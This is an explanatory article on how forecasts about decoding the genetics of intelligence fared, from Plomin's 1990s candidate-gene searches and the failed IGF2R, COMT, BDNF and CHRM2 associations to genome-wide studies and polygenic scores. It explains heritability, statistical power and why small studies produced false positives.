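# Forecasts of how fast the genetics of intelligence would be decoded, from candidate genes to genome-wide studies

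## What does it mean to decode the genetics of intelligence?

The genetics of intelligence is the study of how differences in people's DNA relate to differences in their scores on mental tests. Twin and family studies had connected the two long before anyone could read DNA cheaply, but nobody knew which stretches of DNA mattered. From the 1990s on, geneticists, and later writers on superintelligence, forecast when researchers would find out. Forecasters might use "decoding" for very different achievements, such as finding a single gene or predicting a child's future IQ from a blood sample.

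### Intelligence as tests measure it

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. The psychologist Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904 and named the common element g, for general intelligence. g is a statistical quantity, the single dimension that best accounts for how scores rise and fall together when a large group of people takes a varied set of tests. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) report in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* that g accounts for about 40% of the differences in test scores, and that two quite different sets of tests rank people on g in much the same order. The rest of the differences come from narrower skills such as memory, from the particular test, and from having a good or bad day. Nobody yet knows why the scores correlate.

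An IQ score is an approximate measure of g, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Some tests measure g much better than others, and geneticists have often had to use whatever test a large sample had taken. Much of their evidence comes from UK Biobank, a British health database of about half a million people, whose reasoning test originally had 13 questions and a two-minute limit. Van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026) report in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* that the scores of people who took the test twice correlated at only about 0.6. The test correlates at about 0.55 with general ability as measured by a full set of good tests.

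### Heritability, and what does not follow from it

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences. In its narrow form it is a ratio, h² = V_A / V_P, where V_P is the total variance of the trait and V_A is the part that comes from adding up the effects of genetic variants. The classic way to estimate it is to compare identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. *Understanding the effects of education through the lens of biology* explains that researchers double the difference between the correlations for the two kinds of twins. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.80 and fraternal twins' at 0.55, the estimate is 2 × 0.25, or 50%. Deary and colleagues give about the same figure for intelligence across all ages. Plomin and Deary (2014) report in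 *Genetics and intelligence differences* that heritability rises from roughly 20% in infancy to 60% in adulthood.

A heritability of 50% means that genetic differences account for half the variation in intelligence in one population at one time, not that half of anyone's intelligence comes from their genes. The online essay *Heritability* illustrates this with native language. If everyone on Earth had the same DNA, people would still differ just as much in their native language, so its heritability is zero, even though nobody could speak at all without human genes. Making schooling and nutrition more equal raises heritability without changing anyone's DNA.

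The environment can still affect a highly heritable trait. Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, point to the Flynn effect, the rise in average test scores over the twentieth century. American scores rose 18 points between 1947 and 2002, which genetic change cannot explain. They also stress that heritability within a population does not show what causes differences between populations.

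The heritability of intelligence matters a good deal to forecasters because it limits how much of the differences between people a DNA test can account for. Its size is disputed. Turkheimer argues in *Missing Heritability Revisited* that twin studies almost certainly overestimated it, and Lala and Feldman cite models that lower the heritability of IQ to between 29% and 42% by allowing for what parents pass on through upbringing. Deary and colleagues, however, cite a DNA-based study of a large sample that included families, which put it at 54%, close to the twin result, though that method cannot separate the effect of a child's own genes from the effect of the parents' genes on the home.

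### From single letters to a prediction

The human genome is about three billion letters long, and any two people differ at fewer than one letter in a thousand. A SNP (single-nucleotide polymorphism, pronounced "snip") is a position where people commonly differ by one letter. Everyone has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, and so carries zero, one or two copies of a given version of a SNP. A cheap chip can read hundreds of thousands of these positions at once.

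Geneticists measure the importance of a SNP by variance explained, the share of the differences in a trait that it accounts for. If half of all the copies of a SNP in a population carry the version that goes with higher scores, and each of those copies goes with 0.3 extra IQ points, the SNP explains 0.02% of the variance. It would take 2,500 such SNPs to explain half. This effect size is realistic. Plomin and Deary report that in a study of years of schooling in more than 125,000 people, the strongest variant explained 0.02% of the variance when researchers checked it in a new sample.

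Researchers look for such variants in two ways. In a candidate-gene study, they use biology to pick a few variants in advance, perhaps in a gene that helps brain cells signal to one another, and test whether people with different versions score differently. In a genome-wide association study, or GWAS, they test hundreds of thousands or millions of SNPs one by one, without guessing in advance which ones matter. With a million tests, the ordinary one-in-twenty standard of statistical significance would produce about 50,000 false hits by chance. Geneticists therefore use a much stricter threshold for GWAS results, called genome-wide significance, which requires p below 5 in 100 million, or one-twentieth divided by a million. A very small effect meets this threshold only when the study is very large.

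A polygenic score puts the results of a GWAS to work. Benjamin, Laibson and colleagues, in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, written for a consortium that runs such studies, describe how to build one. The GWAS supplies an estimated effect for every SNP. Software then turns the effects into weights, correcting for the fact that neighbouring SNPs tend to pass together from parent to child and would otherwise count the same signal several times. Finally, for a person who was not in the GWAS, one multiplies each weight w by the number of copies x that the person carries, and adds up:

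score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

A polygenic score often sums the estimated effects of all the SNPs on the chip, including the great majority that did not reach genome-wide significance. So it can predict intelligence to some degree even when few of the individual associations are certain.

SNP heritability is the share of differences in a trait that all the measured SNPs could account for if their effects were known exactly. Researchers can estimate it without identifying any specific variants, by checking whether unrelated people with slightly more similar DNA also have slightly more similar scores. Deary and colleagues put it at 20–30% for intelligence. As Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, SNP heritability sets an upper bound on prediction from those SNPs. A polygenic score approaches that bound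 only as the GWAS behind it grows.

A direct genetic effect is the effect of a person's own DNA on that person. A SNP can also be associated with higher test scores because parents who carry it provide a different home environment, because people tend to choose partners like themselves, or because it is more common in groups with better schools. In *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026) controlled for the parents' DNA in nearly 5,000 British families to isolate direct effects, and found that polygenic scores were then less strongly associated with children's IQ.

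### Four milestones

In the modest sense, decoding means finding a first variant that passes the threshold in one sample and shows the same association in another. Replication is the hard part. Plomin and Deary mention a GWAS of 1,500 children that found a variant explaining 0.5% of the variance in intelligence, but the same variant showed no effect in a study of 18,000 children. Even for this milestone, a forecaster should specify what counts. One version of the *APOE* gene is reliably associated with slightly lower scores in old age and explains about 1% of the variance, but Deary and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how well ageing neurons repair themselves, so calling *APOE* a gene for intelligence would be a stretch.

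Finding many such variants is a separate milestone because it requires much larger samples. In the largest GWAS of intelligence so far, van den Berg and colleagues found 620 variants in 490,700 people. The number of variants found is a poor guide to how well anyone can predict a person's score.

Decoding the genetics of intelligence requires a predictor of stated accuracy. The percentage of variance explained, R², is not enough to state that accuracy, so it helps to convert it into the typical error of a predicted IQ, 15 × √(1 − R²) points.

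| Variance explained | Typical error, in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 0% (guessing 100 for everyone) | 15.0 |
| 4% | 14.7 |
| 10% | 14.2 |
| 25% | 13.0 |
| 50% | 10.6 |
| 89% | 5.0 |

As a predictor improves, its error shrinks slowly at first, so it can be useful for research on large groups but nearly useless for one child. A forecaster also has to say what the score predicts and in whom. Studies often use years of schooling as a proxy for intelligence, and Lala and Feldman cite a score for schooling that explained 11–13% of the variance among people of European ancestry but 1.6% among African Americans.

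The most demanding milestone is causal knowledge good enough to guide embryo selection or gene editing. Choosing among one couple's embryos requires a score that captures direct genetic effects, because the embryos share their parents and future home, and the part of a score that reflects those doesn't help distinguish between them. It doesn't require knowing how any variant works, and corn and cattle breeders long selected without that knowledge. Benjamin and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that causal genetic effects supply no more than a third of the predictive power of scores for social and behavioural traits. Their example is a schooling score that explains about 12% of the variance, with causal effects accounting for about 4 percentage points of that. The *Supplementary Material* to a preprint of the study by van den Berg and colleagues includes advice against using its results on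 embryos, partly for this reason and partly because variants associated with higher intelligence also tend to raise the risk of autism.

Editing DNA requires still more knowledge. A SNP may predict scores only because it sits next to the variant that affects them, in which case changing the SNP would achieve nothing. Wainschtein and colleagues write that the causal variants for most human traits remain largely unknown. Even less is known about how those variants would affect the brain, and Deary and colleagues call the gap between genetic findings and test scores "massive".

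These milestones can be far apart, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a geneticist forecasts that within fifteen years researchers will find variants that affect intelligence, and that a DNA test at birth will therefore predict a child's adult IQ to within about five points. Fifteen years later, researchers have found 200 replicated variants, each explaining 0.02% of the variance. The geneticist was right about finding the first variant and about finding many, but wrong to infer that such a test would follow. Together the 200 variants explain 4% of the variance, and the test's typical error is 14.7 points, against 15 for a test that ignores DNA. Reducing the error to five points would require a predictor that explains 89% of the variance. That is more than the heritability of intelligence on almost any estimate, so the forecast about the test could not have come true at any date.

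### Dates and conditions

Forecasts also differ in when they can be checked. A forecast with a date, such as "by 2010", can be checked when that date arrives, while a conditional one, such as "once a million people have been tested", can be checked only after the condition is met. Stephen Hsu, a physicist who advised the Chinese sequencing company BGI, made a conditional forecast in a 2013 interview, Muehlhauser's *Stephen Hsu on Cognitive Genomics*. He guessed that about a million genotypes, together with g scores for the same people, would be enough to find most of the additive genetic variance in g. He declined to say when that would happen, and expected the test scores to be harder to get than the DNA.

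The wording of the condition matters as much as the number in it. By 2018 researchers had run a GWAS on 1.1 million people, but it studied years of schooling, so it did not test Hsu's guess. The study of 490,700 people by van den Berg and colleagues comes closer, though the researchers estimated many of the test scores from other information. Some conditions are too vague to check. Plomin and Deary wrote in 2014 that, given "sufficiently large samples", researchers could in principle trace up to half of the heritability to common SNPs. That may well be true, but no failure could count against it, because anyone could reply that the sample was too small. A conditional forecast gives a date only when combined with a forecast of how fast samples will grow, and either forecast can be wrong even if the other is right.

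Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Hsu, ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. Writers on superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human range, saw smarter people as one possible route to it, alongside artificial intelligence. The most ambitious version they discussed was iterated embryo selection, which would involve choosing the best of a batch of embryos, making eggs and sperm from its stem cells, combining them into new embryos and choosing again, without the 15 to 20 years that normally separate human generations. Hsu thought that genetic variants already present in the world's population could combine to produce minds far beyond any in history. But embryos can't take intelligence tests, so without a genetic predictor that works between siblings, the choice in each round would be random.

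## What did the gene hunters of the 1990s expect, and what did they find?

In the early 1990s Robert Plomin, an American behavioural geneticist who spent most of the decade at the Institute of Psychiatry in London, began looking for the DNA behind differences in intelligence. Hardly anyone else was trying. "I knew nobody else would be crazy enough to do it," Plomin recalls in Scientific American's *Searching for Intelligence in Our Genes*. He and his collaborators therefore made most of the decade's forecasts and ran most of the studies that proved them wrong.

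### Why a few dozen genes seemed likely

In *Blueprint*, Plomin (2018) writes that everyone hunting for genes in the 1990s assumed that a few genes accounted for most of the heritability of psychological traits. Ten genes that each explained 5% of the variance would have added up to a heritability of 50%, and a study of 200 people could have detected any one of them.

Plomin's statements at the time were more cautious. In 1995 his team was already planning samples large enough to detect effects well below 1% of the variance, and by 1998 he was talking about some fifty genes. "Everyone" also leaves out sceptics such as the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, who forecast the opposite. But fifty is still a small number, and Plomin told Scientific American he thought nobody had expected even the biggest effects to fall below 1%.

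Geneticists had some evidence for expecting effects of this size. They had traced many rare forms of intellectual disability to single genes and had recently had success with common conditions too. Petrill, Plomin and colleagues (1996), in *DNA Markers Associated with General and Specific Cognitive Abilities*, mention a version of *APOE* that raises the risk of late-onset Alzheimer's disease about sixfold, and a region of chromosome 6 linked to reading disability. If one gene could account for about 15% of the differences in people's liability to Alzheimer's, then 1% or 2% of the differences in IQ seemed a modest guess. Nobody knew in 1994 that *APOE* would turn out to be an exception.

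Cost also led researchers to assume that some genetic effects would be fairly large. A laboratory had to read each marker (a spot where people's DNA differs, which also stands in for the DNA around it) separately in each person, so a study could include a few hundred people at most and detect only fairly large effects. Plomin now calls the assumption wishful thinking. In 2001 his team acknowledged that nobody yet knew the distribution of effect sizes for any complex trait. They assumed there were a few larger effects and many tiny ones, and planned to find the largest first. With such small samples, this could work only if the largest effects were big enough to detect.

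### A hundred markers near brain genes

Plomin's first search was the IQ QTL Project. A QTL, or quantitative trait locus, is a place in the genome where a difference in DNA slightly raises or lowers a trait, rather than causing a disorder outright. The team took blood from white children aged 6 to 12 who lived around Cleveland, Ohio. The first sample had 24 children with high IQs (averaging 130), 18 with low IQs (averaging 82) and 21 in between. A second sample, for replication, was more extreme, with 27 children averaging 142 and 17 averaging 59. Comparing the two ends of the scale gives a study more power for its size, but 107 children is still a tiny sample.

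In this candidate-gene study, the team picked 100 markers in or near genes that might matter to the nervous system, such as the gene for nerve growth factor, and compared how often each version occurred in the high and low groups. The team then used the second sample to retest the markers that had differed in the first. Eight markers looked promising enough for further analysis, but only one, EST00083, was also significant in the second sample. Chance alone would produce about five significant differences in the first round of 100 tests.

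EST00083, a marker associated with IQ, came from a collection of DNA sequences active in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. Unexpectedly, it lay in the mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures, which have their own small genome that children inherit only from their mothers. In *Allelic associations between 100 DNA markers and high versus low IQ*, Plomin, McClearn and colleagues (1995) therefore urged caution until the association had more support. They estimated that their samples could detect effects of about 2% of the variance, and said they were collecting samples four times larger to detect effects well under 1%.

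Meanwhile, the team kept analysing the eight markers. In the 1996 paper, Petrill and colleagues used data from 86 of the children to test whether the markers affected general ability (g) or narrower skills such as memory and spatial reasoning. They tied four markers to g and three to specific abilities, and called the results preliminary support for a theory of how abilities are related. Seven of the eight markers had already failed to replicate in the second sample, so much of what the paper analysed was probably noise.

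The reported link between EST00083 and IQ lasted only a little longer. In *Failure to replicate a QTL association*, Petrill, Ball and colleagues (1997) still found the association in 51 high-IQ and 51 average children, but some of those children came from the original samples. They did not find it in new samples of 40 people with extremely high IQs and 50 with average ones. A separate German study, *Mitochondrial DNA marker EST00083 is not associated with high vs. average IQ*, compared 47 members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, with 77 other adults and also found no association.

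### IGF2R and its fifty expected companions

By then Plomin had a better candidate, *IGF2R*, the gene for a receptor that binds an insulin-like growth hormone. He announced it on British television in November 1997. "I really think this is a breakthrough," he said (Associated Press, *Scientist Finds 'Intelligence' Gene*). Arthur (1997) pointed out in the *Independent* that day that no journal had yet published the result (*Gene link claimed with intelligence*). Geneticists knew the gene for its role in growth before birth and suspected that it suppressed tumours, but nobody had connected it with intelligence.

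*A Quantitative Trait Locus Associated With Cognitive Ability in Children*, by Michael Chorney, Plomin and ten others, came out in May 1998. This time the team tested 37 markers along one arm of chromosome 6, which was already well mapped, rather than choosing genes for their biology. They found a difference at a marker inside *IGF2R*. One version of the marker had a frequency of .303 among 51 children with an average IQ of 136, and .156 among 51 children with an average IQ of 103. Each group had 102 copies of the gene, so the gap was about fifteen copies.

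The team then repeated the comparison with 52 children whose estimated IQs were all above 160. The children came from a national talent search in which children and young teenagers took the American college entrance exam about four years early. The version had a frequency of .340 in this group and .169 in 50 new children of average ability. Two more groups, one gifted in mathematics and one in verbal skills, differed from the average children in the same direction, but the differences were only marginally significant (p = .06 and .08). This was respectable evidence for 1998. It was better than the evidence for EST00083 because the second comparison repeated the first almost exactly.

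The University of Alberta's *Genes for Genius?* (1998), a summary for teachers, gives the claimed effect as at most 2% of the variance, or about 4 IQ points. These figures are consistent, because a version of a gene with frequency *p* that adds *a* points per copy contributes 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² to the variance. With *p* = .16 and *a* = 4, the contribution is about 4.3, which is 1.9% of the total variance of 225 (the square of IQ's standard deviation, 15). The researchers argued that an effect this small would never be useful for genetic testing.

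Other geneticists doubted there was any effect. *A Gene for Genius?* (2012), a blog's rough copy of a *Newsweek* article from May 1998, quotes two of them. Neil Risch of Stanford said that anyone who checks 37 markers may find a difference by chance, and that the same techniques had produced genes for schizophrenia and novelty-seeking that nobody could replicate. Andrew Feinberg of Johns Hopkins worried that the marker might reflect ancestry. The team had included only white children to prevent this, but it found the brightest group through a national search and the comparison group around Cleveland, so the two groups' European ancestors could still have come from different places.

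In the *Newsweek* piece, Plomin said *IGF2R* was "not a genius gene" and at most one of many, but he also said he had looked at two more chromosomes and had "many other hits". The most precisely dated forecast of the episode, and the least plausible, came from an unnamed psychologist who, if the copy is accurate, expected a prenatal test for the gene within two months.

The publisher of Plomin's planned book, *Genes and Genius*, was less cautious. In its blurb, it called *IGF2R* "the gene for intelligence" and said Plomin's team expected to find "several more genes" by the time he finished the book in June 2000. According to a Progress Educational Trust report, probably from 2000, Plomin said that researchers would find genes for intelligence, each a small part of the whole, and that together they would give "a significant source of prediction". He was eventually right, but prediction required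 far more variants than he had in mind.

### The news reaches the Extropians

The 1998 paper quickly reached people who hoped to raise human intelligence through technology. Among them were the Extropians, an early group of transhumanists, who want to use science to overcome human limits. They did much of their talking on an email list, where Clark (1998), in *An IQ Gene*, reported on 8 May that geneticists had found the first marker for a gene with "a weak but statistically real effect on IQ". He passed on the figures of 2% and 4 points, and Plomin's confidence that more such discoveries would soon follow. Six days later Clark added, from the *New York Times*, that Plomin thought about fifty genes were probably responsible for the difference between the children with IQs of 100 and those with IQs of 160, and that *IGF2R* was just the first.

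Anders Sandberg, who later worked on human enhancement at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, answered the first message within the hour. In *Re: An IQ Gene* (1998), he called the news less exciting than it sounded. He took *IGF2R* for an immune gene and suggested that children with strong immune systems simply have more time and energy for school. He thought the time to cheer would be when researchers linked intelligence to proteins in the brain.

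This was a sensible warning, since a gene can be associated with test scores indirectly. But Sandberg accepted the association as real and called it promising, whereas Risch and Feinberg doubted it, and the correlation he was explaining soon disappeared. His test for real progress was also unreliable, because the first hundred markers had come from genes relevant to the nervous system and had led to nothing.

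### What fifty genes would have meant

Fifty genes that each explained 2% of the variance would account for all the differences between people, but heritability is only about 50%. So if Plomin's two numbers were both right, *IGF2R* had one of the larger effects and the average was nearer 1%.

If that had been true, the search would have ended early, because a study of about 4,000 people has a good chance of detecting a 1% effect even at genome-wide significance. A cheap test of fifty markers would then have explained half the variance in IQ, with a typical error of 10.6 points. It would have been too inaccurate to replace an IQ test but far better than anything the actual search produced. Because the genetic variance among siblings is about half that in the population, a couple who picked the highest-scoring of ten embryos could have expected a gain of 11 or 12 points over an average one.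 In 2001 Plomin's team listed, among people's fears about their work, that parents using IVF might select embryos with more genetic strengths.

If intelligence depended on only fifty genes, there would also be a limit to how far selection could raise it. Suppose the better version of each gene has a frequency of one half. Each copy is then worth about 2 points, and the average person has 50 of the 100 possible good copies. Someone with all 100 would be roughly 100 points above average, if the effects kept adding up. Plomin doubted that any child in his study had all fifty genes. If the same variance were spread over thousands of variants, selection could go much further beyond the smartest people alive, but finding those variants requires studying far more people.

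### The scan of 1,842 markers

In 1998 Plomin decided to search the whole genome, but he had far too little money to do it the usual way. Reading one marker in one person cost about ten pence, so reading 10,000 markers in 1,000 people would have cost almost £1 million.

The team pooled DNA to reduce the number of readings. They mixed equal amounts from all the high-IQ children in one batch and from all the average children in another, then measured how common each version of a marker was in each batch. Testing 3,500 markers in each of 400 children would take 1.4 million readings. Pooling reduces that to 7,000 if no measurement is repeated. Pooled measurements are less accurate, so the team read any promising markers again in each child separately.

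The early results were encouraging. The team tested 213 markers on chromosomes 4 and 22 and found 17 that differed between the groups, when about ten would be expected by chance. After a second sample and individual testing, they nominated three markers on chromosome 4 as QTLs for g. The most confident forecasts of the period date from these years. In *DNA*, Plomin and Crabbe (2000) predicted that "in a few years" many areas of psychology would be awash in specific genes that influence behaviour, and that the work would then shift from finding genes to understanding what they do. In 2001, Plomin and his colleagues made the same forecast for cognitive abilities, on the condition that geneticists first sequenced the whole human genome and catalogued its variants.

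The full scan, which the team also published in 2001, had five stages. A marker had to pass each one to reach the next.

| Stage | Test | Markers left, of 1,842 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pooled DNA of 101 children with an average IQ of 136 and 101 with an average IQ of 100 | 108 |
| 2 | Pooled DNA of 96 children with IQs above 160 and 100 with an average IQ of 102 | 6 |
| 3 | The stage 1 children, tested individually | 4 |
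| 4 | The stage 2 children, tested individually | 2 |
| 5 | 196 children with IQs above 160, together with their parents | 0 |

The last stage examined which versions of the two remaining markers parents had passed on to their very bright children. A parent with two different versions of a marker has an equal chance of passing on either. If the children had received one version clearly more than half the time, it would suggest that the marker, or something close to it, affects intelligence. Differences in ancestry between groups can't produce such a result, because the test compares the version a parent passed on with the one the same parent did not. Neither marker passed the test. A separate check suggested that ancestry didn't explain the earlier positive results, so they were most likely due to chance, though the effects may have been real but too weak for 196 families to confirm.

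The failure had two possible explanations. The effects may have been too small to detect in a few hundred children, or the markers may have been too far apart. A marker can only reveal an important variant that lies very close to it, and the team calculated that they might need 100,000 markers to rule out such variants. Plomin preferred the second explanation. He admits in *Blueprint* that he had many technical reasons to distrust the results, but that the main reason was what they implied. Taken at face value, they meant that no single variant explained as much as 2% of the variance, and that finding variants with smaller effects would take huge amounts of time and money with no guarantee of success.

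In November 2002, Hill, Chorney and colleagues reported in a two-page letter, *A Quantitative Trait Locus Not Associated with Cognitive Ability in Children* (2002), that they had failed to replicate the link between cognitive ability and *IGF2R*, the one gene that was supposed to be certain. Four of the letter's five authors, including Plomin, had signed the original paper, which appeared in the same journal. It was the second time the team had withdrawn its own best result. The several more genes expected by June 2000 had not been found either.

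### Waiting for the chips

Around the year 2000, companies began to sell the first DNA chips, which offered one remaining way to test whether more markers would help. These chips read thousands of SNPs rather than hundreds of thousands. Psychologists had high hopes for them. A column from that time in the Association for Psychological Science's *Psychology in a Post-Genomics* series predicted that "SNPs on chips" for behaviour would arrive before long and provide an early warning system for psychological disorders. It also warned that researchers would need large samples to find genes of small effect.

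Plomin says he "pounced on" the first chip and used it on a sample of 6,000 British children. The chip had about 10,000 SNPs and cost £400 per person. The biggest effects explained 0.2% of the variance and did not replicate. He calls this his third false start, after the candidate genes and the 2001 scan.

Plomin's group tried again with fifty times as many SNPs in *Genome-wide quantitative trait locus association scan of general cognitive ability* (Butcher, Davis and colleagues, 2008). They pooled the DNA of 458 low-scoring and 402 high-scoring seven-year-olds, then tested the 47 most promising SNPs individually in 3,195 other children. Six passed the ordinary standard of significance and one passed a stricter standard. None explained more than 0.4% of the variance, although the study had a 95% chance of detecting an effect of that size in any SNP it tested individually.

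This was strong evidence against the idea that fifty genes each explained about 1% of the variance. The markers were now dense enough to pick up most common variants, so it was hard to attribute the failure to find such genes to gaps between markers. Butcher and colleagues concluded that the effects were probably "much smaller than previously assumed". They also combined the six SNPs into a polygenic score, which correlated at 0.11 with g, explaining about 1.2% of the variance. That was an overestimate because they had picked the six using the same children, but they were right that scores built from many more SNPs would be useful for prediction.

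Plomin and Crabbe had expected many genes to be found within a few years, but this didn't happen until 2018, when a study of almost 300,000 people found more than 200 associations with intelligence. A decade earlier Plomin had nearly given up. In *Blueprint* he writes that he found it very hard to believe the effects were so small, and that "it was easier to think that something must be wrong with my studies". He considered retiring to live on a sailboat, but decided to stick with genetics after hitting a half-sunken shipping container one night on a practice voyage across the North Sea.

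## Why did the candidate genes for intelligence fail to replicate?

Other teams soon joined Plomin's in the search. By 2009, researchers had reported more than 15 candidate genes for cognitive ability in eight years, according to *No association between cholinergic muscarinic receptor 2 (CHRM2) genetic variation* (Lind, Luciano and colleagues, 2009). Researchers usually picked genes with a known function in the brain, and often tested people already taking part in a study of something else, such as schizophrenia or alcoholism.

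### COMT, BDNF and CHRM2

The best-known candidate was *COMT*, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. Neurons at the front of the brain rely on dopamine when a person holds something in mind. A common SNP changes one building block of the enzyme from valine to methionine, and the methionine version (Met) is about a quarter as active. People with Met should therefore keep more dopamine at the front of the brain and do better on tasks that depend on it.

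*Effect of COMT Val108/158 Met genotype on frontal lobe function* (Egan et al., 2001) tested this on 175 people with schizophrenia, 219 unaffected siblings and 55 controls. The participants sorted cards by a rule that changed without warning, and the researchers counted how often each person stuck to the old rule. People with more copies of the Met allele made fewer of these errors. This variant explained 4% of the variance in errors (p = .001).

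The biological case for *BDNF* was even stronger. The gene codes for a protein that helps strengthen connections between neurons, and rodents deprived of the protein are worse at learning their way around. A SNP in it also swaps valine for methionine. In *The BDNF val66met Polymorphism Affects Activity-Dependent Secretion of BDNF and Human Memory*, Egan, Kojima and colleagues (2003) put both versions into rodent neurons and found that cells with the Met version released less of the protein when stimulated. They also tested 641 people, and those with two copies of Met remembered less of two short stories half an hour after hearing them (p = .02). But the SNP made no significant difference to memory for word lists or to card sorting. The researchers suggested that remembering word lists may depend less on the hippocampus.

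*CHRM2*, the gene for a receptor that responds to the chemical messenger acetylcholine, seemed the safest of the three because several groups had linked it to IQ, including one in Minnesota in 2003 and a Dutch one in 2006. Dick and colleagues (2007), in *Association of CHRM2 with IQ*, then found associations at several SNPs across the gene. Washington University announced in a press release that the team had "confirmed" the link in more than 2,150 members of 200 families. Danielle Dick, who led the study, said *CHRM2* was "not a gene for intelligence" and that a single variant might shift scores by two to four points. People with all the good variants might score 15 to 20 points above people with all the bad ones, though she acknowledged that this difference wasn't statistically significant. She guessed that 100 genes or more could influence intelligence, which was twice Plomin's 1998 figure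 but still far too low.

Two years later Lind and colleagues tested the Minnesota group's SNP in 2,091 Scots, 758 older English people and 1,537 Australian teenagers. They also tested other SNPs in the gene, 29 in the Australians and seven in the English sample. None was significantly associated with any measure of cognitive ability.

### Thirty-two tests

Chabris, Hebert and colleagues (2011), in *Most Reported Genetic Associations with General Intelligence Are Probably False Positives*, did the same for many candidates at once. They took all 13 SNPs that appeared in both a 2009 review of published associations and their largest dataset. These included SNPs in *COMT*, *BDNF* and *CHRM2*. Two of the 13 together define the e4 version of *APOE*, so there were 12 genotypes to test. Ten of these were also available in two other samples.

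| Sample | People | When they took the tests | Genotypes tested | Significant (p < .05) | Expected if each explained 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin high-school graduates and their siblings | 5,571 | In 11th grade | 12 | 0 | 8.7 |
| Framingham Heart Study, Massachusetts | 1,759 | Between ages 40 and 100 | 10 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Swedish male twins | 2,441 | At about 18, for military service | 10 | 0 | 3.4 |
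| Total | 9,771 | | 32 | 1 | 14.7 |

If none of the genotypes had any effect, 32 tests would produce an average of 1.6 significant results by chance, and the researchers got one. The last column assumes that every genotype explains 0.1% of the variance, a small effect for this literature. Many participants were related, which reduces the information in the samples, but even after a conservative allowance for this, the expected number of significant results was 10.6.

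The one significant result was for a SNP in *SSADH*, also called *ALDH5A1*. This gene was perhaps the strongest candidate of all. Rare mutations in it cause intellectual disability and seizures, and *A Genomewide Scan for Intelligence Identifies Quantitative Trait Loci* (Posthuma, Luciano and colleagues, 2005) describes its association with intelligence as the only one from Plomin's programme that survived rigorous correction for the number of tests. The version that Plomin's team had linked to high ability went with higher scores in Framingham (p = .04) but lower scores in Sweden, and it showed no association in Wisconsin.

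The predicted effects of *COMT* and *BDNF* also failed to replicate. In all three samples, people with more copies of the *COMT* Met version scored slightly lower, although the dopamine theory predicted higher scores. People with more copies of the *BDNF* Met version scored slightly higher, although they were supposed to have worse memories. None of these differences was significant, and they are probably noise.

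Faulty DNA readings could also have produced these negative results, so Chabris and colleagues checked that the Wisconsin data showed associations known to be real. People with the e4 version of *APOE* were more likely to report a parent with Alzheimer's disease (p < .0001). Average body mass index was 27.5, 27.9 and 28.3 in people with zero, one and two copies of a version of *FTO*, a gene already linked to weight (p < .001). In the Swedish sample, they estimated that all the measured SNPs together accounted for 47% of the variance in g. The sample was small for such an estimate, and the figure is well above the 20–30% that geneticists now accept, but it suggested that the Swedish data contained a genetic signal that did not come from these ten genotypes.

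The results also limit how large the effects could be. If the 12 genotypes had jointly explained even 0.52% of the variance, a test in the Wisconsin sample would have had a more than 99% chance of detecting it. Each genotype therefore probably explained less than 0.05% of the variance on average, though one or two could have explained more than 0.1% if the rest had no effect.

Researchers who pooled studies of the narrower skills in the original results, card sorting for *COMT* and story recall for *BDNF*, had found little there either. *Meta-analysis of the cognitive effects of the catechol O-methyl transferase gene* (Barnett, Scoriels and Munafo, 2008) found no association between *COMT* and most of the six kinds of test it examined, though it did find one with IQ of about one point. *BDNF Val66Met and cognition* (Mandelman and Grigorenko, 2012) combined 31 samples totalling 7,095 people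 and found no significant association between *BDNF* and memory, general ability or any other measure.

### How small studies produced false genes

The first problem was sample size. The literature on *BDNF* and general ability included 11 studies with an average of 382 people each. The strongest common variants for intelligence explain about 0.02% of the variance, and a study of that size would detect such a variant about 6% of the time. At a significance threshold of .05, it would also produce a false positive for a variant with no effect 5% of the time, so a significant result was almost as likely for a variant with no effect as for a real one.

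The significance threshold should depend mostly on how likely a variant was to have an effect before anyone tested it, but researchers defended the lax threshold on the grounds that they were testing only a few variants, not a million. The genome has more than ten million SNPs common enough to study. If ten thousand of them affect intelligence, the chance that any given one does is 1 in 1,000.

Suppose researchers around the world test 100,000 such SNPs, each in a study with a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. That is generous for the time. Of the 100,000 SNPs, 100 matter, and the studies detect 20 of them. The other 99,900 do nothing, but 5% of them, or 4,995, pass the threshold anyway. Journals now have 5,015 significant results to print, of which 20 are true, or 0.4%. In general, with a prior chance π, power P and a threshold α,

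share of significant results that are true = πP / (πP + (1 − π)α)

At the genome-wide threshold of 5 in 100 million, and with power still at 20%, the 99,900 SNPs with no effect would produce an average of 0.005 false positives, compared with 20 true ones, so nearly every positive result would be real. But keeping the power at 20% under the stricter threshold takes about 17 times as many people.

Researchers chose candidate genes using prior knowledge, such as that a gene works in the brain, which should improve the odds of finding a real link to intelligence but would have to improve them enormously.

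| Chance beforehand that the SNP matters | True share of results with p < .05, at 20% power | The same, at 6% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 31% | 12% |

Even if biological knowledge had made the candidates a hundred times better than random SNPs, most of the positive results would have been false, and there was little reason to think the candidates were that good. A large share of all human genes are active in the brain, so researchers could tell a plausible story about thousands of them. The work on *BDNF* in neurons may well be right, but showing that a SNP changes a cell doesn't establish how much it changes a test score.

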